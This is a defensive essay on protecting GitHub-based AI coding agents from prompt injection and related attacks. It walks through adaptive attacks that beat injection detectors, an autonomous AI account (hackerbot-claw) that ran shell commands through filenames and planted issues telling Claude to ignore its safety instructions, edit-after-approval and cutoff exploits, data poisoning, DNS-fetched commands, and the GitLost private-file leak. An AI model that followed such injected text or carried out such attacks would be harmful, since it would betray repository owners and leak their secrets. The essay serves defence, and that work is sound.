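To catch more of these requests, a screener needs information that the text doesn't contain. It could check whether a package exists and how old it is, or whether the code that a report's author wants removed was added to fix a vulnerability. The same problem affects instruction files. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports that leading injection detectors don't reliably identify malicious rule files.

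### Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most published detection rates come from fixed collections of known attacks. A real attacker can change a text until it gets through.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Four were detectors that screen text before or after the model reads it. An automated search revised each attack using the detector's response, and more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, compared with 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text.

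The search had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Most attackers on GitHub don't have this advantage, since a stranger who posts an issue usually sees only what the agent does. But the lack of a score may not help the defender much, because an attacker can run a publicly available detector on their own computer and revise a text before posting it. In a contest to beat the defences, more than 500 participants, often with limited feedback, together succeeded in every scenario.

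Repeated attempts help attackers even against strong models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate with a hundred would have been 99%. The paper concludes that detectors and similar defences guarantee nothing against an adaptive attacker but are worth having as one layer among several.

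Some newer defences have resisted attacks better. *AttriGuard* (2026) examines what caused each of the agent's tool calls, instead of looking for suspicious text. Adaptive attackers with 200 queries per case succeeded in about 7% of cases when the agent used Gemini 2.5 and 10% when it used a Llama model. The defence's own developers measured these rates on only 61 cases, and several earlier defences also looked strong until somebody else attacked them.

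Checks in ordinary code can be harder to get around than defences that rely on a model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to protect secrets in a model's prompt against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but a program that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secret out in 15,000 attacks. A coding agent's harness could similarly search the agent's posts for its access token, including encoded forms, since the passage in issue #28575 called for the token in disguised form. This kind of search can't find a subtle flaw in a patch, however.

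*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that defences last longer when they depend on something the attacker can't easily change, such as provenance. A screener that considers the author's role is therefore harder to beat than one that reads only the words.

### Datadog and hackerbot-claw

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, screens nearly 10,000 pull requests a week with a system called BewAIre. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe its two stages in *From single pull requests to full software packages*. An inexpensive model reads every change and clears most of them. If it finds something suspicious, a stronger model investigates with tools that list earlier commits, look up the author's history and check packages against a database of known vulnerabilities.

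On 690 test changes, the second stage reduced the number of false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. The one remaining error must have been a missed attack. With a sample of this size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.4%, which would mean some 40 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume. The first stage also mistook web addresses that imitated Datadog's for real ones, so the engineers added a fixed list of likely imitations.

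In February 2026 the system faced a real attacker, an account called hackerbot-claw that described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The account was attacking automated workflows in well-known projects, and InfoQ (2026) reports that it ran its own code in five of the seven repositories it targeted. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes its attack on Datadog on February 27. The attacker put a shell command in the name of a file, and a workflow pasted the names of changed files into a script.

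| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The attacker opens a pull request |
| 5:26:42 | The workflow runs the command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 | BewAIre alerts the security team |
| 5:44:30 | The attacker opens another pull request |
| 5:44:45 | The workflow runs the new command |
| 5:46:45 | The attacker uploads a harmless commit to a new branch |
| 16:28 | Datadog merges a fix |

BewAIre's alert was correct and fast, but the workflow had already run the attacker's command 16 seconds earlier. The workflow ran the attacker's next command 18 minutes after BewAIre flagged the account, because an alert didn't stop the account's pull requests from starting workflows. To prevent this, the workflow would have had to wait for BewAIre's verdict. Datadog's other protections kept the damage small. The attacker couldn't change the main branch, approve a pull request or reach any critical secrets.

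About two hours after the first pull request, the same account opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where a workflow used Claude to assign new issues to teams. They contained instructions for Claude to relabel every open issue, edit the file that lists who must approve changes, and ignore particular safety instructions in the workflow's prompt, so the attacker had evidently studied that prompt. Claude recognised both attempts and carried on with its normal task. Hamsen and colleagues attribute the refusals to the triage model rather than to BewAIre, which they describe as screening code changes. They add that even if Claude had obeyed and the attacker had managed to run code, the workflow had no sensitive secrets to steal and no permission to create pull requests.

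## Edits after approval and the withdrawal of trust

A screener's verdict and a maintainer's endorsement apply only to the version of a text that was checked. If the author edits the text afterwards, the agent may read words that nobody has checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Git commits mostly avoid the problem because Git names each commit by a hash of its content. Changing the files changes the name, so an agent that asks for the approved commit by that name can't receive a different one. An issue, however, keeps the same address when its text is edited. A branch likewise keeps its name, which points to whichever commit somebody uploaded last.

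GitHub Next bases an object's trust partly on whether a maintainer has endorsed it "at some point". If an issue has been edited since then, the maintainer may have endorsed a version that no longer exists.

### An approved issue that changes

Jun, the outsider whose feature request a maintainer marked "human-reviewed", could exploit this. The times below are invented:

| Time | Event | Level under GitHub's published rules | Level if the approval covers one version |
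|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Jun opens a harmless request | `none` | `none` |
| 10:10 | A maintainer reads it and adds "human-reviewed" | `approved` | `approved` |
| 10:20 | Jun edits the request and adds a hidden instruction | `approved` | `none` |
| 10:30 | A coding agent with a floor of `approved` asks for the request | `approved`, so the agent receives the instruction | `none`, so the gateway withholds it |
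| 10:40 | Jun restores the original wording | `approved` | `approved` |

Labels and reactions on GitHub belong to the whole issue or comment and stay in place when its text changes. Under GitHub's rules, the level doesn't depend on when a maintainer endorsed the text or which version they read, and endorsements don't expire. Jun's edited request therefore remains `approved` under those rules. The same happens when someone edits a comment that a maintainer has given a thumbs-up.

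By 10:40 the issue again shows the text the maintainer approved. GitHub marks it as edited, but Jun can delete the malicious version from the edit history.

A project can reduce the risk with a small workflow that removes the approval label whenever someone edits the issue. The workflow takes a few seconds to start, though, and the agent could read the edited issue in that time. The gateway could avoid this delay by comparing the text with the approved version before delivering it.

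### Cutoff times in Claude Code Action

Anthropic's *Claude Code Action* relies on a cutoff time instead of a version. Its revision notes describe a filter that drops comments and reviews posted or edited after the event that triggered the run. The tool also takes an issue's title from GitHub's original notification of that event, because a title fetched later could differ.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains how an attacker could exploit the delay before Claude reads an issue. The attacker first steals a token that can edit other people's issues from a badly configured triage workflow. When a trusted user mentions Claude in an issue, the attacker edits that issue before Claude fetches it. The run passes the permission check because a trusted user started it. Anthropic responded by making Claude ignore issues, as well as comments, edited after the trigger.

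A cutoff is only as reliable as the time it uses. Jha, in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, describes a flaw in version 1.0.185 that let a less trusted collaborator move the cutoff. Someone with GitHub's triage role can comment and manage labels, but can't change code or start a Claude run that does. Jha's test went like this:

1. At 10:01, a maintainer starts a run by adding the label "claude" to an issue.
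2. At 10:02, the triage collaborator posts a comment containing a false release approval.
3. At 10:03, the collaborator removes the label and adds it again.
4. The run looks up the latest time anyone added the label, finds 10:03, and accepts the comment from 10:02.

The maintainer's task was to copy the latest approval value into a file, so the comment didn't need to contain an instruction. A screener looking for instructions would have found none. The false value reached the repository in every run where the collaborator had re-added the label, and in none of the matching runs without that step. Jha used a local stand-in for Claude, so the test shows a fault in the harness but doesn't measure the model's judgement.

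Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity on August 13, 2026, and as of August 24, Jha knew of no confirmed fix. Jha recommends that the tool keep the identity of the event that started the run instead of searching the issue's history for an event that looks the same.

Even a correct cutoff lets through edits made after the maintainer reads the issue but before they trigger the agent. Suppose a maintainer reads an issue at 10:00, the author edits it at 10:04, and the maintainer starts the agent at 10:05 from a page that hasn't refreshed. The agent receives the edit because it came before the cutoff.

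### Approvals that name a version

Tying an approval to a specific version avoids both problems. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes how NVIDIA adopted this for a bot that copies outsiders' pull requests into the project's own repository for testing. The bot used to act when a maintainer commented with a set phrase. An attacker could upload a new commit between the comment and the copying, then restore the reviewed commit, often before the review page refreshed. BoostSecurity reproduced the attack in a lab and reported it in April 2025. Maintainers now have to include the commit's hash in their comment, so the approval doesn't cover anything uploaded later.

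Comparing times is easier to get wrong. A workflow in Jupyter Notebook, a popular programming tool, was supposed to check whether anyone had uploaded changes since the maintainer's comment. BoostSecurity found that the workflow looked for the upload time in the wrong place, got an empty value, and skipped the check without warning. GitHub Security Lab found a similar gap in branch-deploy, a GitHub tool that releases code when a maintainer comments. The tool looked up the latest commit only after the approval, which gave an attacker time to upload another. It also compared the commit's date with the comment's, but an attacker can choose a commit's date because Git takes it from the computer that made the commit.

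GitHub's code-scanning tool, CodeQL, has a rule that flags workflows in which somebody could change a branch after the security check but before the download. The recommended fix is to use a commit hash instead of a branch name.

For pull requests, GitHub already supplies the necessary information. BoostSecurity notes that when a maintainer submits a review, the resulting event contains both the review's text and the hash of the commit that the maintainer was viewing. Issues have no such hash. The harness would have to compute one from the raw title, description and comments that the maintainer saw, and store it where the author can't change it. Before delivering the text to an agent, it would apply this test:

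deliver only if hash(current text) = hash(approved text)

With a separate hash for each comment, a new comment could wait for approval without cancelling the approval of the others.

### What hashes cost in training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described the same problem and remedy for AI training data. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. The people who compile a list see the images once, and everyone who trains a model on them downloads them again later. In *split-view poisoning*, an attacker changes what an address returns in the meantime, for example by buying an expired domain name. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000.

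They proposed publishing a hash of every image so that downloaders could discard any image that had changed. Six of the ten collections they studied now do this. The method stops the attack but also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, but the check would reject them all. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to match it.

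Issues should cause less trouble than five-year-old images, because an agent usually starts work within hours or days of an approval. The main drawback is that a maintainer has to approve an issue again after a harmless correction. A harness can make this quick by showing only the differences between the approved and edited raw texts. It shouldn't skip the review for small edits, since changing one digit of a version number can select a vulnerable package.

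### Snapshots and waiting periods

Instead of withholding an edited issue, a harness can give the agent a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the approved version. In the example, the agent would receive Jun's original request at 10:30. Copilot does roughly this. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, it receives an issue's title, description and existing comments when someone assigns it the issue, and doesn't see later comments. Users have to add new information on Copilot's pull request.

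The harness has to save the copy that the maintainer approved. In 2025, BoostSecurity found that Copilot read an issue about three seconds after being assigned to it, which gave an attacker's program time to swap the text. GitHub has since fixed this. A saved copy does little good if the agent can fetch the live issue with another tool, so the gateway should return the saved copy to that tool too.

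Snapshots can preserve malicious edits that editors soon undo on the live site. Carlini and colleagues studied the snapshots of Wikipedia that its operators release for uses such as training. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles by editing each one just before it was copied, though Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably reduce that figure.

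The researchers suggested holding each snapshot for a while and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. A software project would gain less from waiting, because Wikipedia's editors look for visible vandalism, whereas projects rarely remove hidden text from GitHub. The delay helps only if a person or program examines the raw text during it.

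### Expiry and records

A matching hash shows that a text hasn't changed since its approval, but the project may have since discovered that an attacker controlled the approving account, or a package that the text recommends may have a new owner. An approval should therefore expire, for instance after one task or one week. If it expires too quickly, maintainers may start renewing approvals without reading the text, so the shortest periods are best kept for agents that can do the most damage.

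The harness also needs to record which version of a text each run read. The filtering events in GitHub's log cover texts the gateway withheld, but a project cleaning up after an attack needs to know what the gateway let through. A useful entry would contain the run, the text's address and hash, the time, the approval that admitted the text, and everything the run wrote afterwards. The harness should also save the text, since nobody can reconstruct a deleted version from its hash.

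### Harmful content from outside the repository

Even a harness that checks every file in a repository can miss content that a script downloads later. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI:

1. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running.
2. Claude Code installs the project's package, which stops with an error message that names a setup command.
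3. Claude Code runs the setup command to fix the error.
4. The setup script reads a text entry from DNS, the internet's address directory, and runs it as a command.
5. The command gives the attacker control of the developer's account on that machine.

The harmful command was in a DNS entry and never in the repository, so the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the hash of any file in the project. Hall and Engelbrecht describe one working attack and don't give a success rate.

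Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats Mozilla's point that code review and scanning tools can't detect the command. But the script that runs the entry's contents is in the repository, where anyone can read it. A reviewer or screener could reject that pattern without knowing what the entry contains.

The attacker could change the entry after it was read but before the agent's run, as in split-view poisoning, so the harness would have to fetch the content once, check it, and run exactly what it checked. Alternatively, the script could include the expected hash of the download and stop if the hash didn't match. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show developers everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch.

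Links in an approved issue have the same weakness. The issue's hash covers the address of the linked page but not its contents.

### Cleaning up after a planted text

Suppose the maintainer discovers Jun's hidden instruction after the coding agent has read it. The maintainer should save the raw text and its edit history as evidence, then stop agents from reading the issue. In a project that counts reactions, removing the "human-reviewed" label may not be enough, because a forgotten thumbs-up from a member could keep the issue at `approved`. A refusal label is safer, but a triage agent with a floor of `none` would still receive the text, so the maintainer also has to delete the passage. Any session that has already read the passage needs to end, since the text is still in its prompt.

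The log then shows which runs read the malicious version. Everything those runs wrote is suspect, and so is every later run that read their output. The maintainer has to repeat the search until it finds no new runs. Without a log, every run that could have read the issue between Jun's edit and the discovery is suspect.

The safest way to repair an agent's notes is to restore the version from before the first affected run. That version may be in an unexpected place, because GitHub's workflows can keep the notes in a comment on an issue or pull request, copy them into files before each run, and write the changed files back afterwards. Deleting Jun's passage would not change that comment.

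**Caches and credentials.** The maintainer should delete every cache that an affected run could write to and rebuild it from clean files. They should also replace any password or token that the run could read. Cline's developers deleted the wrong token, so it is worth testing that the old one no longer works.

If a bad commit has been merged, the maintainer should revert it. The commit will stay in the history, where agents can still read it. Erasing it would give every later commit a new hash, which would disrupt everyone's copies and cancel approvals tied to the old hashes. This is rarely worthwhile unless the commit contains something that people must not see. The maintainer should also withdraw any release that includes the change and publish a corrected one.

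**Forks and other copies.** A project can't edit other people's forks or copies, but it can publish a warning with the hashes of the bad files and some distinctive wording from the passage. The hashes identify exact copies, and the wording helps to find edited ones.

Some effects are permanent. Replacing a stolen token makes it useless, but the attacker keeps any private data already copied with it. People who installed a bad release have to remove it themselves. GitHub emails the text of new issues and comments to people who follow a project, and GH Archive keeps a public record of events, so deleting a passage from GitHub doesn't delete those copies. If somebody has collected the page as training data, the passage may remain there, as the reverted Wikipedia edits would.

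## Checking what goes in versus limiting what the agent can do

Nobody can take back private data once an agent has published it, so a project has to decide beforehand where to stop an attack. It can keep malicious text away from the agent, or it can accept that some will get through and limit the harm an agent can do by obeying it. Few people reject either measure outright, but people disagree about which one a project should rely on.

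### The case for limiting the agent

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that are dangerous in combination. GitHub repeats the list in its slides on Agentic Workflows and links to Willison's essay:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs untrusted content that delivers the instruction, an agent that can fetch private data, and an outside channel to send the data through. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. No setting makes a model impossible to deceive, but a project can usually withhold private data or close the channel with ordinary settings.

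The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has likewise advised designers to expect some injections to succeed and to limit the damage. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, gives compatible advice for automated workflows, with or without an agent. Its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends granting extra permissions only where a workflow needs them and restricting outbound traffic so that secrets can't leave.

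Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* argues that a filter tuned to known phrasings will miss new synonyms. Kiteworks sells access controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the adaptive attacks on detectors described earlier support it. The argument is weaker against trust floors, which ignore a text's wording.

### The case for keeping text out

The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can do harm without stealing anything. In the GitInject tests, for example, a planted instruction file got reviewers to overlook a security flaw. Even if a project limits a review agent to posting one comment, that comment can still be wrong.

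GitHub Next adds that most agents give every comment and description equal weight, so even harmless chatter can confuse an agent and waste tokens. Limiting the agent's actions doesn't prevent this. GitHub Next describes filtering as a counterpart to those limits, with filtering controlling what an agent can view and limits controlling what it can export. It relies on the limits to contain the bad inputs that the filter misses.

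Much of the disagreement arises because projects fear different kinds of harm. A program can block a forbidden action, such as sending a file to an unknown server, but somebody has to repeat a review to discover that it left something out.

### GitHub's layers in order

Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the system's full release to October 28. Its design starts by limiting what the agent can do. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. Integrity filtering then adds a check on what goes in.

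The workflow also cleans up the text of the issue or comment that triggered it. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this step shortens very long texts, removes links to unapproved sites and replaces the angle brackets around HTML tags with parentheses. It treats HTML comments the same way but keeps the words inside them, so a hidden instruction like the one in issue #28575 would still reach the model.

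Isolation is the lowest layer. All the steps of an ordinary workflow job share one virtual machine, where a program can read passwords that another program needs. GitHub puts the agent in a *container*, a walled-off environment on that machine. A coding agent needs compilers and other tools, so GitHub lets it read much of the file system but hides selected folders by putting empty ones in their place. This isolation depends on the operating system and the container software, and a flaw in either could undermine the layers above.

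GitHub also keeps secrets out of the agent's container. The agent's requests to its model go through a proxy in a separate container, and the proxy holds the key. The gateway likewise holds the token for GitHub's tools, so a deceived agent can't paste either one into a comment. But GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to check who is calling, so malicious code inside the agent's container could apparently still run up the project's bill for the model.

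A firewall then restricts the agent's web traffic to a list of approved domains. This can interfere with ordinary work. In one test run recorded in GitHub's *feat* (2026), a change to Agentic Workflows, the firewall blocked a server that supplies packages for the Go programming language, and the build failed, probably as a result. The firewall also can't prevent every leak, because an agent allowed to comment on GitHub can publish data there.

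The last layer checks the changes the agent proposes. The agent has read-only access while it runs, and a component called *safe outputs* stores its proposed comments, labels and pull requests until it finishes. Ordinary code then checks whether the project allows each type of change and whether the agent has exceeded a set limit, such as three pull requests. It also removes unwanted content, including known secrets. A second model examines the proposals for leaks and malicious code. If they pass, a separate job with write permission carries them out.

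By default, the second model is the same kind as the first, and it receives the original prompt as context, so text that deceives one may deceive the other. Projects can set this check to warn instead of block. In the record of the July change, a check in warning mode produced no result, and the workflow still opened its pull request, with a notice that a person had to review it.

These layers protect only the work that passes through them. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permissions. GitHub's default strict mode won't build a workflow whose agent has write permissions, so a project should leave that mode on. The Comment and Control attacks of April 2026 showed that protections applied while an agent runs can fail too.

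### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

On July 6, 2026, Levi, who leads research at Noma Security, disclosed GitLost, an attack on Agentic Workflows. The workflow in the demonstration started whenever someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue and replied with a comment, and it could also read other repositories in the organization.

The issue looked like a sales executive's note after a customer meeting, with a short to-do list. One item was a request for the contents of a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file, a short README, and posted its contents publicly. GitHub's safeguards had blocked some versions of the request, but Levi kept changing the wording until a version with an added linking word got through.

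An outsider can open an issue on a public project but normally can't assign it, so this workflow also needed a maintainer or an automated rule to assign the issue. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

The configuration that Levi published shows most of the settings:

| Setting | Value in the demonstration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow's declared permissions | Read only | The agent couldn't change any files |
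| Token for GitHub's tools | Could read the private repository | The agent could fetch the file |
| Permitted output | A comment | The agent could publish what it had read |
| Check on where private data may go | Accepted everything | Nothing stopped the comment |
| Trust floor | Filled in when the workflow ran | Unknown |

GitHub states in its guide to the tools that an agent can normally read its own repository and public ones, and that a project has to add a credential, such as this token, before the agent can read other private repositories. Developers who commented on Levi's demonstration issue therefore objected that the researchers had created the danger themselves by giving a token for private code to an agent that answers strangers. GitHub's documentation already advised against such broad access.

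The objection describes the setup accurately, but a demonstration has to create the condition it tests. Some organizations probably have a similar setup, since one token for everything is more convenient than one for each repository, though GitLost doesn't show how many do.

### What GitLost says about each position

The missing trust floor makes it hard to say whether input filtering would have worked. A floor of `approved` would have removed a stranger's issue if the agent had fetched it through GitHub's tools, but not if the workflow had copied the text into the prompt. An issue from the researchers' own account might have passed the floor.

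Even a working floor wouldn't have protected the private file. Integrity filtering checks whether a text is trustworthy enough to read, and everything in a private repository counts as `approved`. It doesn't check who may see the text afterwards, and GitHub Next says it "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

Screening would also have had trouble catching the request, because it read like ordinary office business. The check on outgoing secrets would have had trouble catching a README, because it looks for exact matches with known passwords and tokens.

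Most of the limits on the agent worked as designed but didn't prevent the leak. The agent couldn't change the private repository, and it didn't need to contact an unapproved server to leak the data, because its job was to post a comment. Restricting its read access to its own repository would have stopped the leak, because it would have had nothing private to disclose, whatever the issue asked for. GitLost therefore supports the first position, provided that the limits cover what an agent can read as well as what it can change.

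One commenter in the Hacker News discussion of Levi's disclosure proposed achieving this by never giving an agent permissions that the person using it lacks. An agent answering a stranger's issue could then read only what the stranger could read. This rule is harder to apply when an agent reads texts by several people, since the agent would have to use only the permissions that all of them share.

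Levi also favours limits, saying in SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* that the remedies rely on isolation, staged review and narrow credentials instead of trying to filter out the injection. But Noma also recommends cleaning user input or separating it from the agent's instructions, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

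GitHub didn't answer The Register's questions about the attack. Levi had proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub hadn't added it when the story broke. Kiteworks reports that GitHub later updated its documentation.

GitHub may since have closed the gap in the software. The change it merged on July 12 lets a project opt out of protections against private data flowing to public places, which implies that newer versions have such protections by default. Strict mode rejects a blanket opt-out. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and GitHub Next's warning about leaks may predate the change. Either way, a project can restrict GitHub's tools to the workflow's own repository by setting `allowed-repos` to `current`.

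### Three jobs compared

How much a project should rely on each kind of check depends on the agent's job:

| Job | Affordable checks | Service lost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label strangers' issues | Remove outsiders' hidden text; read one repository; allow only labels from a fixed list | Written replies; attempts to reproduce the bug | Wrong labels |
| Review outsiders' pull requests | Load instruction files from the target branch; hold no secrets; post comments but never approve | Automatic approval; test results, unless a separate job runs them | A flaw that the review leaves out |
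| Maintain merged code | Set the floor at `merged`; restrict the network; let a person merge each change | Use of open issues and recent discussion | Malicious code that is already in the project or a dependency |

**Triage of strangers' issues.** A triage agent needs a trust floor of `none`, so the project has to rely on limits. These barely interfere with the agent's work, because it needs to do so little. A wrong label is also easy to correct if somebody notices it. The worst case is probably that an attacker gets the agent to mark a report of a serious vulnerability as unimportant, so a maintainer should check a sample of the issues labeled low-priority.

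Restricting an agent's output to labels slows data theft but doesn't prevent it. An agent that picks one of 16 labels reveals at most log₂(16) = 4 bits per issue. A token made of 40 random letters and digits contains about 238 bits, so an attacker whose instructions always worked could extract it with 60 issues. If the agent could apply any combination of the 16 labels, each issue could reveal 16 bits and the attacker would need only 15 issues. The agent should therefore have no access to secrets, even if it can only apply labels.

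Limiting what an agent can do helps least when the agent reviews outside pull requests. A deceived agent can leave a flaw out of its review, and the review will look normal to any check on outputs. Withholding the pull request would prevent the deception, but the agent would have nothing to review. The project can still withhold what the agent doesn't need, such as the contributor's description and the discussion thread, though the agent loses some context. An attacker could then move the instruction into a code comment, which the agent has to read.

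The agent's review is useful for finding problems, but a review that finds none is weak evidence that the code is safe. Maintainers who then skip reading the code themselves give up their most important protection. A project that can't spare someone to read outsiders' changes shouldn't merge them based only on the agent's review.

**Maintenance from merged code.** An agent that updates documentation or tidies code can work almost entirely from text that maintainers have accepted, so a high trust floor restricts it little. The remaining risks come from anything harmful that people accepted without noticing, and from packages the agent downloads during a build, which the trust floor doesn't cover. Limits on what the agent can do matter more here, because running the project's tests was the most dangerous task in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. Keeping secrets out of the container protects them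 even when the tests run malicious code, and a person still has to merge the result.

### What newcomers lose

Checking input by who wrote it mostly disadvantages people who are new to a project. GitHub's maintenance guide describes a setting that skips a run before the agent starts, based on the author's association with the repository. This saves money and stops a stranger from steering the agent, but members then get automatic feedback within minutes while first-time contributors, who probably need it more, get none.

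The disadvantage can also perpetuate itself, because people become contributors by getting a change merged, and maintainers are less likely to merge a change that their tools never show them. Maintenance agents don't add to this problem, because merged code has the same level whoever wrote it.

Endorsement removes the disadvantage but takes time. If strangers file 200 reports a month and a maintainer spends two minutes reading the raw text of each, the reading takes almost seven hours a month. At Gemini CLI's rough rate of one attack in 2,000 posts, the maintainer would encounter about one attack every ten months, or one per 67 hours of reading. That time would be badly spent on an agent that can only add labels. It might be worthwhile for an agent that could publish a release to millions of machines, although removing the agent's release credentials would be less work.

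The earlier split between a triage agent that reads everything and a coding agent that requires a higher trust level for what it reads reduces this drawback. If the triage agent has no secrets and can read only public text, the project can also let it post a limited number of comments marked as automatic. Newcomers then get a quick first answer, and a maintainer needs to read only the reports and changes that go on to the coding agent.
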